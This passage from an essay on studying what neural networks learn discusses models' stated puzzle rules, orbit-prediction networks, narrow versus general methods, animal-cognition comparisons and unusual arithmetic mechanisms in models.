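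This weakens the case for trusting stated rules. Beger and colleagues defended using them by checking whether each rule described the grid the model had produced, and it did in 92% to 98% of the text puzzles. But Haiku's explanation would pass the same check, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. So a match between rule and answer doesn't show that the rule produced the answer.

Some stated rules are still better evidence than others. People nearly always explain addition by carrying, so a model trained on their writing would probably give the same explanation whatever method it had used. But for the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number of the colour, and remove the first two. Few people would write that rule, so imitation of human explanations can hardly account for it. The models in the ConceptARC study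 also reasoned at length before answering, so a rule they wrote may have helped to produce the grid. A researcher could test this by replacing the rule before the model writes the grid and checking whether the grid changes to match.

A stated rule can also suggest a new test. Many of the rules Beger and colleagues saw relied on the numbers that represented colours, so they replaced these digits with symbols in two public sets of similar puzzles. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the easier set and from 23% to 15% on the harder one. The researchers would expect these drops if the model was using the numbers, but symbols may also be harder for it to read, as they were in some letter-string puzzles.

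Nobody checked whether the people in the ConceptARC study described their reasoning accurately, so doubting only the models' stated rules would be a double standard.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Researchers can also find out what a network has learned by training it on a related task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in the training data.

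The simulated planets obeyed Newton's law of gravity:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The force F between the sun and a planet depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. G is a constant. Long before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted orbits very well by treating them as ellipses, without knowing about this force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network, like Kepler, predicted orbits without the force law or had learned Newton's law.

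They trained it further on a small number of examples in which the right answer was the force on a planet. If the network had already learned to calculate forces, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions were poor. After training it more, they used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave another model the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law.

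The five formulas are good evidence that the network was not applying Newton's law to the new task. They are weaker evidence that it had learned five laws of its own, because searching for a formula that fits inaccurate predictions is likely to produce a different one each time.

Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on the moves of Othello, a board game. They further trained one of these networks to reconstruct the board after a series of moves. Even its incorrect boards often had exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had apparently learned enough about the board to predict legal moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

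### Kepler or Newton, depending on the training

A failure to transfer has several possible causes. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the problem to how Vafa and colleagues had presented positions to the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network initially had no information about which bins were next to each other. A probe of the trained network recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this roughly will have trouble calculating distances, and therefore forces.

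Liu and colleagues trained new networks with the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding random noise so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions each network received. With only two, a probe could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999. With 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but a probe could recover the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998.

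For short time steps Δt, a standard approximation explains why two positions lead to forces:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network that sees only the last two positions has every term on the right side of the equation except the acceleration, which depends on the force. To predict accurately, it has to work out the acceleration in some form. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

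Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they haven't shown directly which information either network relied on. The equation is a separate reason to think the network with two positions uses the force. The other network is harder to interpret, because a probe can read both the ellipse and, less accurately, the force from it.

The ellipse-fitting network predicted better over long stretches, so it would score higher on ordinary orbits. But a spacecraft that fires its engine leaves its ellipse, and a network that can only continue ellipses should then mispredict its path. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to predict better in situations outside its training, but they did not test this.

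### General methods and collections of narrow rules

A solver that has found the general rule for a puzzle should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

Some of these failures may be slips. A solver that knows the rule but makes a mistake on one grid in ten will get all ten right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To tell a slip from a narrow rule, a researcher has to check which grids it got wrong. Slips should be scattered, while a narrow rule should fail whenever a particular feature changes.

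Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the example grids. It solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles when trained on three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when trained on 24. The extra examples probably ruled out many of the partial rules that fit the first three.

Mondorf and colleagues then examined the models' internal activations. In Qwen's middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activations. About 73% of the time, a puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation (chance is 50%). Matching the puzzles for visual similarity reduced this only to about 72%. This suggests that the model represents operations in a fairly general way. However, Mondorf and colleagues point out that they did not intervene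 on these representations, so they don't know whether the model uses them to solve the puzzles.

When a network learns addition, it can be hard to tell whether it uses a general method or a set of special cases. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) examined a network trained to add five-digit numbers. The rarest difficult cases are sums like 55555 + 44445, in which a carry passes through every column. They make up 0.002% of sums, so a test of 1,000 random sums would include none of them about 98% of the time. The network had learned a separate circuit for each kind of difficult case, though these circuits shared intermediate results. If its special cases cover every possible sum, it can add as reliably as a network with a single procedure. Researchers can use the mechanism to identify which rare sums to check.

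### Looking inside an animal

Probing and intervention are possible with animals, but only for part of the brain. Neuroscientists can record from some of a rat's neurons while it runs a maze, and can stimulate or silence some of them. With an artificial network, anyone who has the weights can read and change every activation.

For many questions about animals and children, behaviour is still the main evidence. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* gives the example of how children represent numbers. Psychologists infer these representations from behavioural experiments because little is known about the detailed neural mechanisms, and they have studied chimpanzees and birds in a similar way. Behaviour can reveal a mechanism when the experimenter controls the right cause, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans by moving his own head.

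Researchers can have full access to a network and still not fully understand it. Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

### Methods unlike ours

Haiku doesn't add the way people are taught to, but concluding that it therefore can't add would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism.

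*Modular addition* provides a clearer example of an unfamiliar method that works. In modular addition, the count returns to zero at a fixed number, as on a clock. If it restarts at 10, then 5 + 7 = 2. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes earlier work on a network that did such sums by rotating around a circle. In this example, each unit is a tenth of a turn, or 36 degrees. Adding 5 and 7 means turning 180 degrees and then 252 degrees. The total is 432 degrees, which is one full turn plus 72 degrees, or two units. Few people would add this way, but it gives the right answer for any pair of numbers.

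Language models may do something related. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, they represent numbers on a helix, a corkscrew shape. A position on a helix can record both a number's size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the cycle of last digits.

It is more useful to ask how widely a method works than whether it is human. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku used one part of its addition method, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, in many contexts besides arithmetic exercises. One was a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. To predict the year of publication, Haiku in effect added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

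The same question applies to the unintended rules in ConceptARC. Beger and colleagues don't call these rules incorrect, and note that unfamiliar ways of reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. Sorting colours by number is a narrow rule because it can fail when the colours change. But in a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues counted this as unintended because it relied on neighbouring cells rather than the idea of a container. An area that connects to the edge is outside any closed shape, whatever its size or outline, so this part of Gemini's rule would also work on new shapes.
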